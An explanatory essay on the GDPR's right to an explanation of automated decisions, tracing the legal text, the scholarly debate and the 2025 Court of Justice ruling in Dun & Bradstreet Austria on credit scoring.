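# The GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions, and whether it supports a broader social right

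## What does the GDPR say about explaining automated decisions?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied directly in every member state since May 2018. It gives people rights when an organisation lets a computer decide something important about them, such as whether to lend them money or shortlist them for a job. One of these, usually called the "right to explanation", is the right to learn how or why the computer reached its decision. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contains this right, because the phrase appears in the law's preamble but not in its binding articles. Some writers have also proposed a wider "social right to explanation", which citizens or groups would hold collectively.

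A woman in Austria, known in the court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the EU recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the operator refused because a scoring company's automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the company had reached that result. It answered that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and withheld the rest as a trade secret. An Austrian court held that this was not enough for her to understand how her score had been produced.

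Under the GDPR, CK is the *data subject*, the living person the personal data are about. The scoring company is a *controller*, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and must give the data subject the information the law requires. The company *profiled* CK. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour.

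### Articles and recitals

CK's rights under the GDPR depend partly on whether the relevant text is in an article or a recital. The law's 99 articles create rights and duties. The 173 recitals in its preamble give the reasons for the articles and guide their interpretation, but they create no binding rules by themselves. The Court of Justice said in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may cast light on a legal rule, but "it cannot in itself constitute such a rule" (quoted in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, 2017).

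Recitals still affect how courts interpret the articles. In a 1997 judgment, the Court held that the operative part of an EU act is inseparable from its statement of reasons, so judges must take those reasons into account when interpreting the act. In practice, a recital has the most influence when the related article is ambiguous, and little when the article is clear. (Wachter and colleagues cite a minority view, held by the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, that recitals can sometimes alter the rules they accompany.) So if a right appears only in a recital, a lawyer has to ask whether any article is ambiguous enough to be read as including it.

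### The binding provisions

Articles 13 and 14 list what a controller must tell people without waiting for a request. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, for instance through an application form, and Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else. Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g), which share the same wording, require the controller to disclose the existence of automated decision-making of the kind covered by Article 22. "At least in those cases", the controller must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for the data subject. The GDPR does not define "the logic involved", but it is roughly the procedure and principles the controller uses to turn data into a result.

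Article 13 requires the controller to provide this information when it collects the data. Article 14 gives the controller a reasonable period of up to about a month. Either way, the person will normally receive the information before there is any decision to explain.

Under Article 15, anyone may ask a controller whether it is processing data about them and, if it is, may obtain the data and other listed information. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, covering the existence of automated decision-making, meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The timing differs, because CK could send an access request after the refusal, when a particular result about her already existed. One of the main points of dispute among scholars became whether the same words can mean something different at that later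 stage.

Under Article 22(1), people have a right not to face a decision that a controller bases "solely on automated processing" (profiling counts as such processing) if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Because of the word "solely", a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the article.

Paragraph 2 lifts the restriction in three cases:

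- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision, and that law also lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Paragraph 3 applies to decisions based on contract or consent. The controller must take suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, including "at least" the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, paragraph 3 does not apply, and the statute itself must provide the safeguards. Paragraph 4 limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. A solely automated decision may use such data only if safeguards are in place, and only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial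 public interest.

Article 12(1) requires whatever a controller communicates under these articles to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", and in clear and plain language. A controller that replied to CK with several pages of unannotated formulae would have trouble meeting that standard, even if the formulae were complete. Article 23 allows the EU or a member state to narrow these rights by legislation, provided that the restriction respects the essence of fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate.

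None of these provisions contains the word "explanation". The articles require controllers to give information about the logic of an automated decision and to let people contest it. One can argue that people must know the reasons for a decision to contest it, but that is an inference from the text.

### Recitals 63 and 71

Recital 63 accompanies the right of access in Article 15 but is broader in one respect. It describes a right to know the logic involved in "any automatic personal data processing", without mentioning Article 22 or significant effects. It also addresses trade secrets, the defence that the scoring company raised against CK. Access should not adversely affect the rights of others, "including trade secrets or intellectual property", but weighing those interests should not result in "a refusal to provide all information to the data subject". A controller may therefore have grounds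 to withhold some information, but not all of it.

Recital 71, which accompanies Article 22, is the only place in the GDPR with an explicit right to an explanation. It gives two examples of the automated decisions it covers, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and electronic recruiting without human intervention. Like Article 22(3), it lists as safeguards the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and challenge the decision. It adds "specific information to the data subject" and the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

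The two lists also differ in reach. The recital's safeguards should apply "in any case", which on its face includes decisions authorised by statute, while Article 22(3) covers only decisions based on contract or consent. A less often quoted passage of Recital 71 concerns the quality of the system rather than what the individual learns about it. Controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling, correct the factors that lead to inaccurate data, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discriminatory effects. In the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the explicit promise of an explanation and the fullest description of a well-run system are therefore both in a recital, which is not directly binding.

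### Kinds of explanation

Much of the later argument depends on two distinctions that Wachter and colleagues drew in 2017 between kinds of explanation. The first concerns what the explanation covers. A *system-level explanation* covers how a decision system works in general, including the kinds of data it uses, the criteria or decision trees it applies, and the purpose of its output. A *decision-specific explanation* covers why the system reached a particular result about a particular person, including which of her data counted and with what weight.

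Suppose a lender gives every applicant 60 points, adds 2 for each year at the current address, subtracts 15 for each missed payment, and refuses anyone who scores below 50. Those rules are a system-level explanation, and they are the same for everyone. An applicant with one year at her address and one missed payment scores 60 + 2 − 15 = 47, so the lender refuses her. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 62. That is a decision-specific explanation, and she can act on it, for example by showing that the missed payment belongs to somebody else.

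The other distinction is whether the controller explains before the decision (*ex ante*, in the legal literature) or after it (*ex post*). Before the decision, usually only a system-level explanation is possible, because there is no result yet to explain. Afterwards, both kinds are possible. Wachter and colleagues allow for an exception when the model is simple and the controller discloses it in full. For example, anyone who knows the rule above can work out the 47 before applying. This isn't possible with complex statistical models, and a person who has read a good general description of the system may still have no idea why it turned her down.

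Recital 71 is the easiest provision to classify under these distinctions. It refers to "the decision reached", in the singular and the past tense, which describes a decision-specific explanation given after the decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply before the decision, so they point towards system-level information. Article 15(1)(h) is harder to classify because its wording matches Articles 13 and 14, but people can invoke it after the decision. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in CK's case on what Article 15(1)(h) requires.

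### Where the wording came from

The ideas behind these provisions are decades old. France's 1978 data protection law barred public bodies and companies from relying solely on an automated profile of a person for any decision that involved judging their behaviour. It also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when an organisation held the results against them.

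Both elements passed into the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. (A directive obliges member states to pass their own laws, whereas a regulation applies directly.) Article 12(a) of the Directive gave people a right to know "the logic involved" in automatic processing of their data, at least for the automated decisions covered by Article 15, the predecessor of the GDPR's Article 22. The only safeguard Article 15 named was an opportunity for people to put their point of view. The GDPR added human intervention and the right to contest the decision, but it also made explicit consent a further ground on which controllers may automate decisions.

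That list nearly included a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues compared the successive drafts and found no such right in the European Commission's original 2012 proposal. In November 2013 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee added one to a binding article, Article 20(5) of the draft, which corresponds to the present Article 22. The article barred profiling measures with significant effects from being based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and it gave people a right to "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

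In its draft of December 2014, the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, instead put explanation in Recital 58, the forerunner of Recital 71. Its version of the article mentioned human intervention, the person's point of view and contestation, but not explanation. The Council's arrangement prevailed in the three-way negotiations that followed, though the final article is stricter in one detail. It introduces the safeguards with "at least", which makes them a minimum, whereas the Council's draft had presented them as examples with "such as".

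The move also made the wording ambiguous. In the Parliament's version, "such assessment" clearly meant the human assessment. The Council replaced "human assessment" with "human intervention" but kept the later phrase, so the "assessment" in Recital 71 no longer has a clear antecedent. The explanation could be of the automated decision or of the decision a person makes after reviewing the case. Most scholars assume it is of the automated decision, which makes better sense of a right meant to help people challenge such decisions, though the drafting history lends some support to the other reading.

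In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would rewrite parts of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would abandon Article 22's structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. Governments seem to have had similar doubts, since an early compromise text in the Council dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The next version also kept the prohibition, according to the presidency's note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026). However, it proposed a new recital to loosen the contract exception, under which an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it instead.

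The Council of the EU's press release of 21 October, *Digital rulebook* (2026), announced the member states' negotiating position on the whole package. Talks on a final text cannot start until the Parliament adopts its own position. In late October it had not done so and had more than 1,000 amendments to work through, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The 2016 wording remains the law until the two institutions agree.

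## Why did scholars disagree about whether the right existed?

The dispute began about two months after the EU adopted the GDPR, with a short paper for computer scientists. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, wrote that the law would let a user "ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision that was made about them". They thought this could force companies to overhaul standard machine-learning techniques, because the models that capture the most complex patterns are usually the hardest to interpret. They also pointed to the new maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Newspapers and technology magazines soon repeated the claim that users would have a right to an explanation.

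Goodman and Flaxman made their legal argument in only a few paragraphs, and its basis changed between versions. According to Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), the 2016 workshop version relied on Recital 71, while a later version dropped the recital and relied on Articles 13 and 14. It was also unclear what kind of explanation Goodman and Flaxman meant. Their abstract describes an explanation of a specific decision, but in the body of the paper they require at a minimum "an account of how input features relate to predictions", so that one could tell which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant. An explanation of how the system works in general could answer both questions.

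### The case against the right

Wachter and colleagues replied in 2017 with a paper whose title flatly denied that the right existed. They took "right to explanation" to mean a right to have a specific decision explained after it was made, and they checked each provision that might contain such a right.

Wachter and colleagues began with Article 22(3), whose list of safeguards omits Recital 71's right to an explanation. The recital could help fill that gap only if the article were ambiguous, and they found it clear, so a controller that provided the listed minimum would comply with the law. They also took the right's move from a draft article to a recital as a deliberate choice by the legislators. They accepted that courts might one day read a duty to explain into the phrase "suitable measures", but called this "only one possible future". Until then, they thought it would be unfair to fine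 companies for breaching a duty that no law had clearly stated, because doing so would conflict with the right to a fair trial and the rule of law.

Wachter and colleagues saw a "timeline problem" in Articles 13 and 14, because controllers normally have to give the required information before making a decision. They concluded that "the logic involved" can only mean how the system works in general. They added that these articles refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3, which contains the safeguards, so the duty to inform cannot be combined with those safeguards to create a right that neither contains.

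Article 15 was a harder case for them, because people can use it after a decision. They conceded that the wording alone could not settle the matter, but thought it favoured a system-level reading. The phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. A credit agency can predict in general that its scores will affect the interest rates people pay, but it makes little sense to ask what consequences it "envisages" from a decision it has already taken. The German version has *angestrebte Auswirkungen*, or "intended consequences", which suggests that the controller must state what it hopes to achieve. And if the drafters had meant Article 15 to cover the reasons for a particular decision, they would probably have used the language of Recital 71, which refers to "the decision reached".

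Wachter and colleagues also relied on experience with the 1995 Directive. In more than 20 years, the courts had hardly clarified its phrase "the logic involved". The limited case law generally entitled people to some information about how a system worked, but to little or nothing about the reasons for a particular result. Wachter and colleagues expected courts to read the GDPR the same way, so they concluded that it contains only a limited "right to be informed". They warned that the law risked being "toothless" and proposed changes to strengthen it.

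### Replies based on "meaningful information"

Selbst and Powles objected first to how Wachter and colleagues defined a right to explanation. The "right to be informed" already entitles people to an explanation of how a system works, so in their view Wachter and colleagues had denied in their title a right that they recognised in the text. They worried that the first company sued under these provisions would cite the title in its defence.

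Selbst and Powles based their own argument on the word "meaningful". The Directive entitled people to "knowledge of the logic involved", whereas the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information" about it, and Wachter and colleagues, they complained, had never analysed the difference. Selbst and Powles argued that the information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who usually has no technical training, and that the test should be what it allows her to do. At a minimum, they argued, she should learn enough to exercise her rights, for instance to judge whether she has a claim for discrimination.

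They preferred this practical test to one based on the value of explanations for personal autonomy. They thought autonomy also mattered, but as a vague interest it would tend to lose to a company's concrete interest in its trade secrets. They also wanted the law to stay flexible above the minimum, because a rule that controllers must always list the main factors behind a decision could keep useful neural networks off the market even when they could be explained well in another way.

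Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between system-level and decision-specific explanations. A trained model is normally deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Someone with a complete account of the model and the applicant's data can therefore work out the decision, as with the points-based lender in the previous section. The applicant already has her data or can get it under Article 15. Selbst and Powles concluded that a meaningful system-level explanation will also explain the particular decision, and that it makes little difference when the explanation is given.

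This argument works well for a scorecard with three rules. It is much less convincing for a complex model, because neither side thought the GDPR requires complete disclosure, and a partial description may not determine the result in a particular case. In an example Selbst and Powles discuss, a controller could test its model to find out how much each type of input matters on average. A typical applicant would learn a good deal from this, but an unusual one would learn nothing. They answer that the unusual applicant has not received meaningful information, and that the right belongs to her as an individual. That may be correct, but the argument then depends on what "meaningful" requires, and it gains little from the fact that the model is deterministic.

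Some of their other replies were stronger. Wachter and colleagues had used the timeline problem to read Articles 13 and 14 narrowly, then applied the same reading to Article 15, where the problem does not arise. The drafting history was also inconclusive, because negotiators reject proposals for many reasons. They might have left explanation out of Article 22 because they thought Articles 12 to 15 already covered it. Finally, Wachter and colleagues had dismissed Recital 71 as non-binding while relying on other recitals to argue that trade secrets could limit what controllers disclose.

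In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), Malgieri and Comandé reached a similar result by reading Articles 13 to 15 and Article 22 as parts of one system. They proposed the term "legibility" for information that is both transparent and comprehensible, and applied it to an algorithm's "architecture" and "implementation", roughly how it is built and how an organisation uses it. A company could publish its source code and still fail this standard, since hardly any of its customers could read it. They recommended that controllers use a "legibility test" to check whether they had met their duty. They thought the test would also benefit businesses, because it could uncover unknown biases in their systems.

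### The argument from contestation

Other scholars started from the right to contest a decision, which is in the binding text of Article 22(3). In a 2017 book chapter, the legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave argued that this right implies some duty to give reasons. For example, an applicant whose file wrongly shows a missed payment can ask for a review, but she has no reason to send proof of the mistake unless she knows the payment counted against her. In *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (2020), Mostowy also relied on the right to contest in arguing for individual explanations after a decision.

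Selbst and Powles did not go as far. They thought Article 22 could not create the right by itself, but that Articles 13 to 15 require enough information for a person to contest a decision. A right derived from Article 15 would cover decisions that a statute authorises, including many by public authorities, while a right derived from Article 22(3) would not.

People can also sometimes contest a decision without a full explanation. A loan applicant who doesn't know how the model scored her can still send the lender new evidence about her income and ask a person to review the decision. The argument shows that people often need some reasons for a decision in order to use their rights, but not how detailed those reasons must be.

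### What the regulators said

The national data protection authorities, the independent regulators that enforce the GDPR, published non-binding guidance that both sides could quote. They issued it through the Article 29 Working Party, their joint body at the time. In draft guidelines of October 2017, which Selbst and Powles quote, the regulators wrote that people can challenge a decision only "if they fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". This is close to the argument from contestation. But in the same draft they described Article 15 as providing "a more general form of oversight", which would not entitle anyone to the reasons for one particular decision.

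The draft also listed what controllers should usually disclose: the categories of data and their source, how the controller built any profile, why the profile is relevant, and how the controller uses it to reach a decision about the person. The regulators considered this generally more useful than a complex mathematical account of the algorithm. They added that a controller that had complied with Articles 13 and 14 should already have given the information due under Article 15. Selbst and Powles took this as support for their view that timing doesn't matter. The regulators' statement fits the opposite view at least as well, because information that a controller can give everyone in advance is unlikely to include its reasons for refusing a particular person.

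The regulators adopted the final guidelines in February 2018. They advised controllers to find simple ways to tell people the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used to reach it, but they kept the narrow reading of Article 15.

### Explanations as the wrong remedy

In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), Edwards and Veale agreed that the law was unclear, but thought that even a clear right would solve less than people hoped. They feared a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information seems to offer a remedy but leaves the problem unchanged. In a shorter article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they compared this with consent to data collection online. Consent had once protected privacy, but it became a formality when companies began to obtain it through long policies that almost nobody reads or can negotiate.

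One of their reasons was the burden on individuals, who have to notice that a system has treated them badly, request an explanation, understand it, and then bring a challenge, often without legal aid. Few people had used the existing right of access to their data, and those who used it effectively were mainly journalists and insiders who knew how the company organised its records. The explanation also comes after the decision, which may be too late to help the person who asked.

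Edwards and Veale also doubted that individual explanations would reveal discrimination. Designers rarely build bias into a system on purpose, and unintended bias may become visible only when someone compares the results for many people. Goodman and Flaxman's paper includes a simulation that illustrates this difficulty, although they designed it to make a different point. They repeatedly generated artificial sets of 500 people, all of whom had the same 95% chance of repaying a loan. A cautious lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around its prediction was above 90%. When non-white applicants made up less than 30% of the population, the lender refused all of them, because the smaller sample made its predictions about them less certain. It could truthfully tell each of them that it was not sure enough of repayment, but that answer would not reveal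 that it had refused every non-white applicant and accepted every white one.

Edwards and Veale therefore looked for tools that would improve systems before they caused harm, and found several in the GDPR. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into the design of their systems. Article 35 requires them to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people's rights, before starting high-risk processing. If the assessment finds a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, the controller must consult the regulator under Article 36. Article 42 encourages voluntary certification, which could cover either the software or the whole organisation that uses it.

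Edwards and Veale acknowledged that these tools have problems of their own. Controllers do not have to publish their impact assessments. Certification schemes depend on their members' fees, which makes them reluctant to punish members. TrustE, an American privacy seal scheme, had a long history of overlooking major data breaches or imposing only weak sanctions.

Edwards and Veale looked to organisations that could act for people after a harm had occurred. Article 80 lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue on her behalf, and allows member states to let such bodies act without authorisation. These bodies would need access to models and data, which courts had been reluctant to order. Edwards and Veale suggested secure depositories, modelled on the facilities where researchers analyse sensitive official statistics. In their 2017 article, they also proposed using the rights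 to erase personal data and to move it to another service.

None of this would tell the applicant wrongly recorded as missing a payment what had gone wrong. Edwards and Veale were arguing about priorities and did not propose abolishing individual rights. Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, also thought the debate had obscured the GDPR's wider rules on accountability for algorithms, but she counted a right to explanation among those rules.

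### Text and purpose

Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Moerel and Storm (2018), in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, described opinions ranging from those of scholars who found only a "limited right to information" to those of scholars who considered this reading too narrow and preferred to interpret the provisions in context. Scholars disagreed roughly over whether to emphasize the text or its purpose, but the disagreement differed for each article of the GDPR.

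The text of Article 22 favours Wachter and colleagues. Nobody disputed that the drafters had left explanation out of the binding list, and the words "at least" permit further safeguards without saying which ones. The argument from contestation fills that gap by relying on the purpose of the listed rights. The timing in Articles 13 and 14 is also a good textual argument for a system-level reading, except for very simple models.

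The GDPR's articles contain nothing as explicit as French law's duty to explain individual decisions. Under an act of 2016 and a decree of March 2017, a French public body that uses an algorithm to decide about someone must, on request, disclose the algorithm's parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, "applied to the situation of the person concerned", in Edwards and Veale's translation.

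The text of Article 15 is much less decisive. The argument from "envisaged consequences" assumes that because this phrase concerns the future, every item in the list must too. But "the logic involved" is a separate item, and a controller can describe both the logic behind a past decision and the effects it expects that decision to have. Selbst and Powles also suggested that the reference to consequences "for the data subject" might narrow "the logic involved" to how the system treats that particular person. They did not choose between these readings. Their main argument starts from the word "meaningful" in the article, but that word doesn't specify how much information is enough, so they relied on the purpose of the right, which was to help people use their other rights.

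A court could therefore accept most of what Wachter and colleagues wrote about Articles 13, 14 and 22 and still find a right to a decision-specific explanation in Article 15. The Court of Justice normally considers a provision's wording, context and purpose together, so arguments from purpose counted alongside arguments from the text. In 2020 Mostowy still described scholars as divided. The Court addressed the question in 2025, in CK's case. Loredan (2026) writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right.

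## What did the Court of Justice decide in 2025?

CK had already won in Austria by the time her case reached the Court of Justice, but she still had no explanation. The Austrian data protection authority had ordered the scoring company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, and in October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the company had infringed Article 15(1)(h). The company then had two weeks to inform CK or adequately explain why it would not, according to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna administrative court that heard the next stage of the dispute. It sent her nothing more, so CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused, saying that the company had already told her enough.

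CK challenged this refusal before the Vienna court, which considered that the city had no power to reconsider a final judgment. The court now had to write the enforcement order itself. Under Austrian law, such an order must name the exact acts the company has to perform and, in a case like this, set a penalty for each day it fails to do so. "Meaningful information about the logic involved" was too vague for that, so the court appointed a university professor to work out what the phrase required in practice.

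The company's account also contradicted what had happened to CK. During the proceedings, the company said its automated rating gave her an especially high credit standing, but the phone operator had refused her because of the company's assessment. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien thought it highly probable that the company's information was false.

### What the expert wanted disclosed

The expert concluded that CK should receive at least four things, which the Court of Justice of the EU lists in its judgment:

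- the personal data that the company had turned into scoring factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind her score;
- the value the company had given her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals would show CK how close she had come to a different result. For example, if a company gives everyone aged 30 to 39 the same value, a woman of 39 can see that her value may change on her next birthday. The expert therefore wanted the company to disclose the neighbouring intervals and their values too. The formula could be simple and cover only the part of the algorithm that had produced CK's rating.

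The expert also wanted CK to be able to check what the company told her. The company would have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would cover at least 25 comparable people and would not be anonymous, according to the non-binding Opinion on how to decide the case that Advocate General Richard de la Tour gave the Court of Justice of the EU in September 2024. Inventing a formula that produces CK's score and those of 25 other people is much harder than inventing one that produces hers alone. But the list would give CK strangers' credit data, and the company maintained that its algorithm was a trade secret.

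In February 2022 the Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law at the request of national courts and leaves them to apply it to the facts. The Court of Justice suspended the case until it had decided another about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In that case, it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. It gave judgment in CK's case on 27 February 2025.

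### How the Court found a right to an explanation

The Court examined the wording of Article 15(1)(h), then its context and purpose. Where the English version says "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions use words closer to "useful", the Romanian version uses one closer to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions emphasise importance. The English and German words can mean both that information is easy to understand and that it has some value. In paragraph 41 the Court treated these meanings as complementary, so in effect the information must have all of these qualities.

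The Court interpreted "logic" in a similar way. The Czech version of the article refers to a "procedure" and the Polish version to "principles", and the Court adopted both. In paragraph 43, it concluded that the article covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to reach a specific result. The article's context also affects the form of the explanation, because Article 12 requires controllers to communicate concisely and intelligibly.

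None of this settled whether a controller must explain the particular decision, so the Court turned to the purpose of the right of access. People generally use that right to check that an organisation holds correct data about them and processes it lawfully. Where a computer has made a decision about them, the Court gave the right a more specific "main purpose" in paragraph 55, which is to let them express their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). It added in paragraph 56 that those two rights would not fully protect people who could not understand the reasons for a decision before challenging it. Mendoza and Bygrave had made the same argument from contestation in 2017, but the Court used it to interpret Article 15 rather than to derive a new duty from Article 22.

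In paragraph 57, the Court cited Recital 71, which states that safeguards "should" include an explanation of the decision, but wrote that the person "must" have the right to one. It then held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation", a phrase it took from the Advocate General. The right covers both how the automated mechanism works and its result.

The Court used Recital 71 to interpret a binding article, rather than relying on the recital alone. Wachter and colleagues had conceded that the article's wording could not settle the question by itself. The Court's method was therefore compatible with their account of recitals, although it reached the opposite conclusion.

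### What the explanation must contain

The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, however complex the calculation is. Under paragraph 59, it is not enough to send her a complex mathematical formula or describe every step in detail, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. Under paragraph 61, she must at least be able to understand which of her personal data the company used in the decision.

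The Court also suggested, in paragraph 62, that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a *counterfactual explanation*. For example, the points-based lender described earlier refused an applicant who scored 47 when she needed 50. Without showing her the whole scorecard, it could tell her that she would have passed without the missed payment, or with the same missed payment and three years at her address instead of one (60 + 6 − 15 = 51).

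The Court offered this as a possibility, and only for profiling like that in CK's case. It did not say how many alternatives a controller must give, or whether they must be changes the person could realistically make. The Advocate General had been more demanding. He thought the information should describe the method, the criteria and their weights, so that CK could understand how the company had taken each piece of information into account. The Court did not mention weights when it set out what the explanation must contain. A controller might therefore argue that it need only name the data it used and supply a counterfactual.

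The Court also answered only part of the expert's case when it objected to formulae. The expert had asked for a simple formula with the values explained, partly so that CK could check the calculation. In paragraph 59, the Court ruled out a complex formula as a substitute for an explanation, but it did not prohibit controllers from providing a formula as well. The Advocate General wrote that controllers may choose to disclose technical details as long as they also explain them, but he did not think the GDPR obliges them to disclose their algorithms.

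### Can the person check the explanation?

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to establish that the company's account is true. The Advocate General said yes and proposed that the information should let her verify an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court agreed with him on many other points but did not repeat this test.

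The judgment did give CK some of what she would need. She can obtain the personal data the company used and check whether they are correct, although paragraph 63 bases this on the general right of access to one's data, not on the right to an explanation. She can also obtain the profile the company actually produced for the phone operator, if the company withheld it. The company had reported a good rating to her, supposedly reached by giving her data "equal weighting". Under paragraph 65, if the actual profile differed from that rating, the company must explain the difference. It must describe how it reached the result that led to the refusal, and a plausible description of some other calculation is not enough.

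CK had reason to be suspicious because she was refused despite a very good score. Many false explanations would contain no such clue. Suppose the company had disclosed a poor score and blamed it on her address, when the main reason was her age. Her data would be correct and the score would match the refusal, so she would have no obvious way to discover the error. A regulator could discover it, since Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work. But the Court did not require authorities to test explanations routinely, and people who see no sign of a mistake have little reason to complain to an authority.

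### Trade secrets and other people's data

The rest of the judgment (paragraphs 67 to 76) concerns information that a controller wants to keep from the data subject. The Court accepted that data protection has to be balanced against other rights, including the protection of trade secrets, but under Recital 63 this should not lead the controller to withhold everything.

The Court therefore held that if a controller believes an answer would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the competent court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the data subject may see. The Court adapted this procedure from its 2023 judgment in *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, which allows a national court to inspect personal data before deciding whether to disclose all or part of them to the other side.

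Paragraph 4(6) of Austria's data protection act excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot fix the result of a balancing exercise in advance when EU law requires one in each case. The company could no longer simply invoke secrecy and leave CK to prove it wrong.

The Advocate General expected serious conflicts to be uncommon because, if controllers do not have to disclose their algorithms, most explanations will not reveal a trade secret. He also thought that the right should not, in principle, extend to other people's personal data. The company could instead help CK understand her result by giving her anonymised examples of similar cases. These would be less intrusive than the expert's list of identifiable people, but also weaker evidence, because CK could not trace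 them to real decisions.

The procedure protects secrets but puts the data subject at some disadvantage. The Vienna court had warned that if only a judge or regulator sees the details, the data subject may be unable to check the explanation or challenge the decision effectively. It asked what information she must receive in any event, and listed seven items, including the influence of each variable on her rating. The Court of Justice combined these questions with several others and set no minimum list, answering only that the authority or court must balance the interests.

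### What changed in the scholarly dispute

The legal scholar Radtke writes in *Right to explanation* that the judgment ends the debate over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation "for the time being". Wachter and colleagues' central claim, that Article 15 gives people only a general description of the system, is no longer a tenable reading of the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), refers in its headline to an explanation of "how the decision was taken in respect of him or her".

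The Court's reasoning is closest to Selbst and Powles's. The Advocate General cited them when he wrote that "meaningful information" must be understood functionally, by what it allows a person to do. He also cited Malgieri and Comandé on the differences between the language versions. But the Court did not adopt Selbst and Powles's argument that a good account of the system also explains each result. It did not discuss the drafting history, or the argument that "envisaged consequences" limits Article 15 to general information about the future.

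Article 15 shares its wording with Articles 13 and 14, which apply earlier, and in paragraph 46 the Court described the three provisions as forming "a whole". The wording therefore doesn't explain why Article 15 would require more specific information than the other two. Radtke resolves this problem with an earlier judgment, *Österreichische Post*, in which the Court distinguished Article 15 from the other two because it gives people a genuine right of access. On this view, Article 15 requires more specific information because the person is asking about her own case, and the controller can supply it once the decision exists. This reading fits the judgment in CK's case well, although the Court did not state it there.

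### After the judgment

The case returned to Vienna for the administrative court to decide exactly what the company owed CK, but the court does not appear to have published a decision. Meanwhile, other Austrian authorities began applying the ruling. On 11 March 2025, less than two weeks after the judgment, the national data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It told them to expect a high standard, under which a general description of the scoring method would probably not suffice and the answer had to address the individual's own case. Agencies that relied on trade secrets would have to give the authority the relevant information so that it could weigh the interests. Agencies could be fined if they failed to answer properly or to cooperate.

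A decision by Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) on 28 May 2025 illustrates why the Court of Justice's procedure for secrets matters. In July 2024, the Austrian court had suspended another person's complaint against a credit agency to wait for the ruling in CK's case. The agency was probably the same one, since both cases involve an agency that merged with another company on 29 September 2021. It had denied making automated decisions and claimed that its method was secret. However, PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency did not identify which information was secret, or submit the material for review despite the Austrian court's repeated requests.

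The agency had also said that it held no specific scores for the complainant, but it emerged during the proceedings that the agency had sent client companies scores in 2016 and 2018 that indicated "very good creditworthiness". PPC Land reports that the court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. The order came more than six years after the complaint of December 2018.

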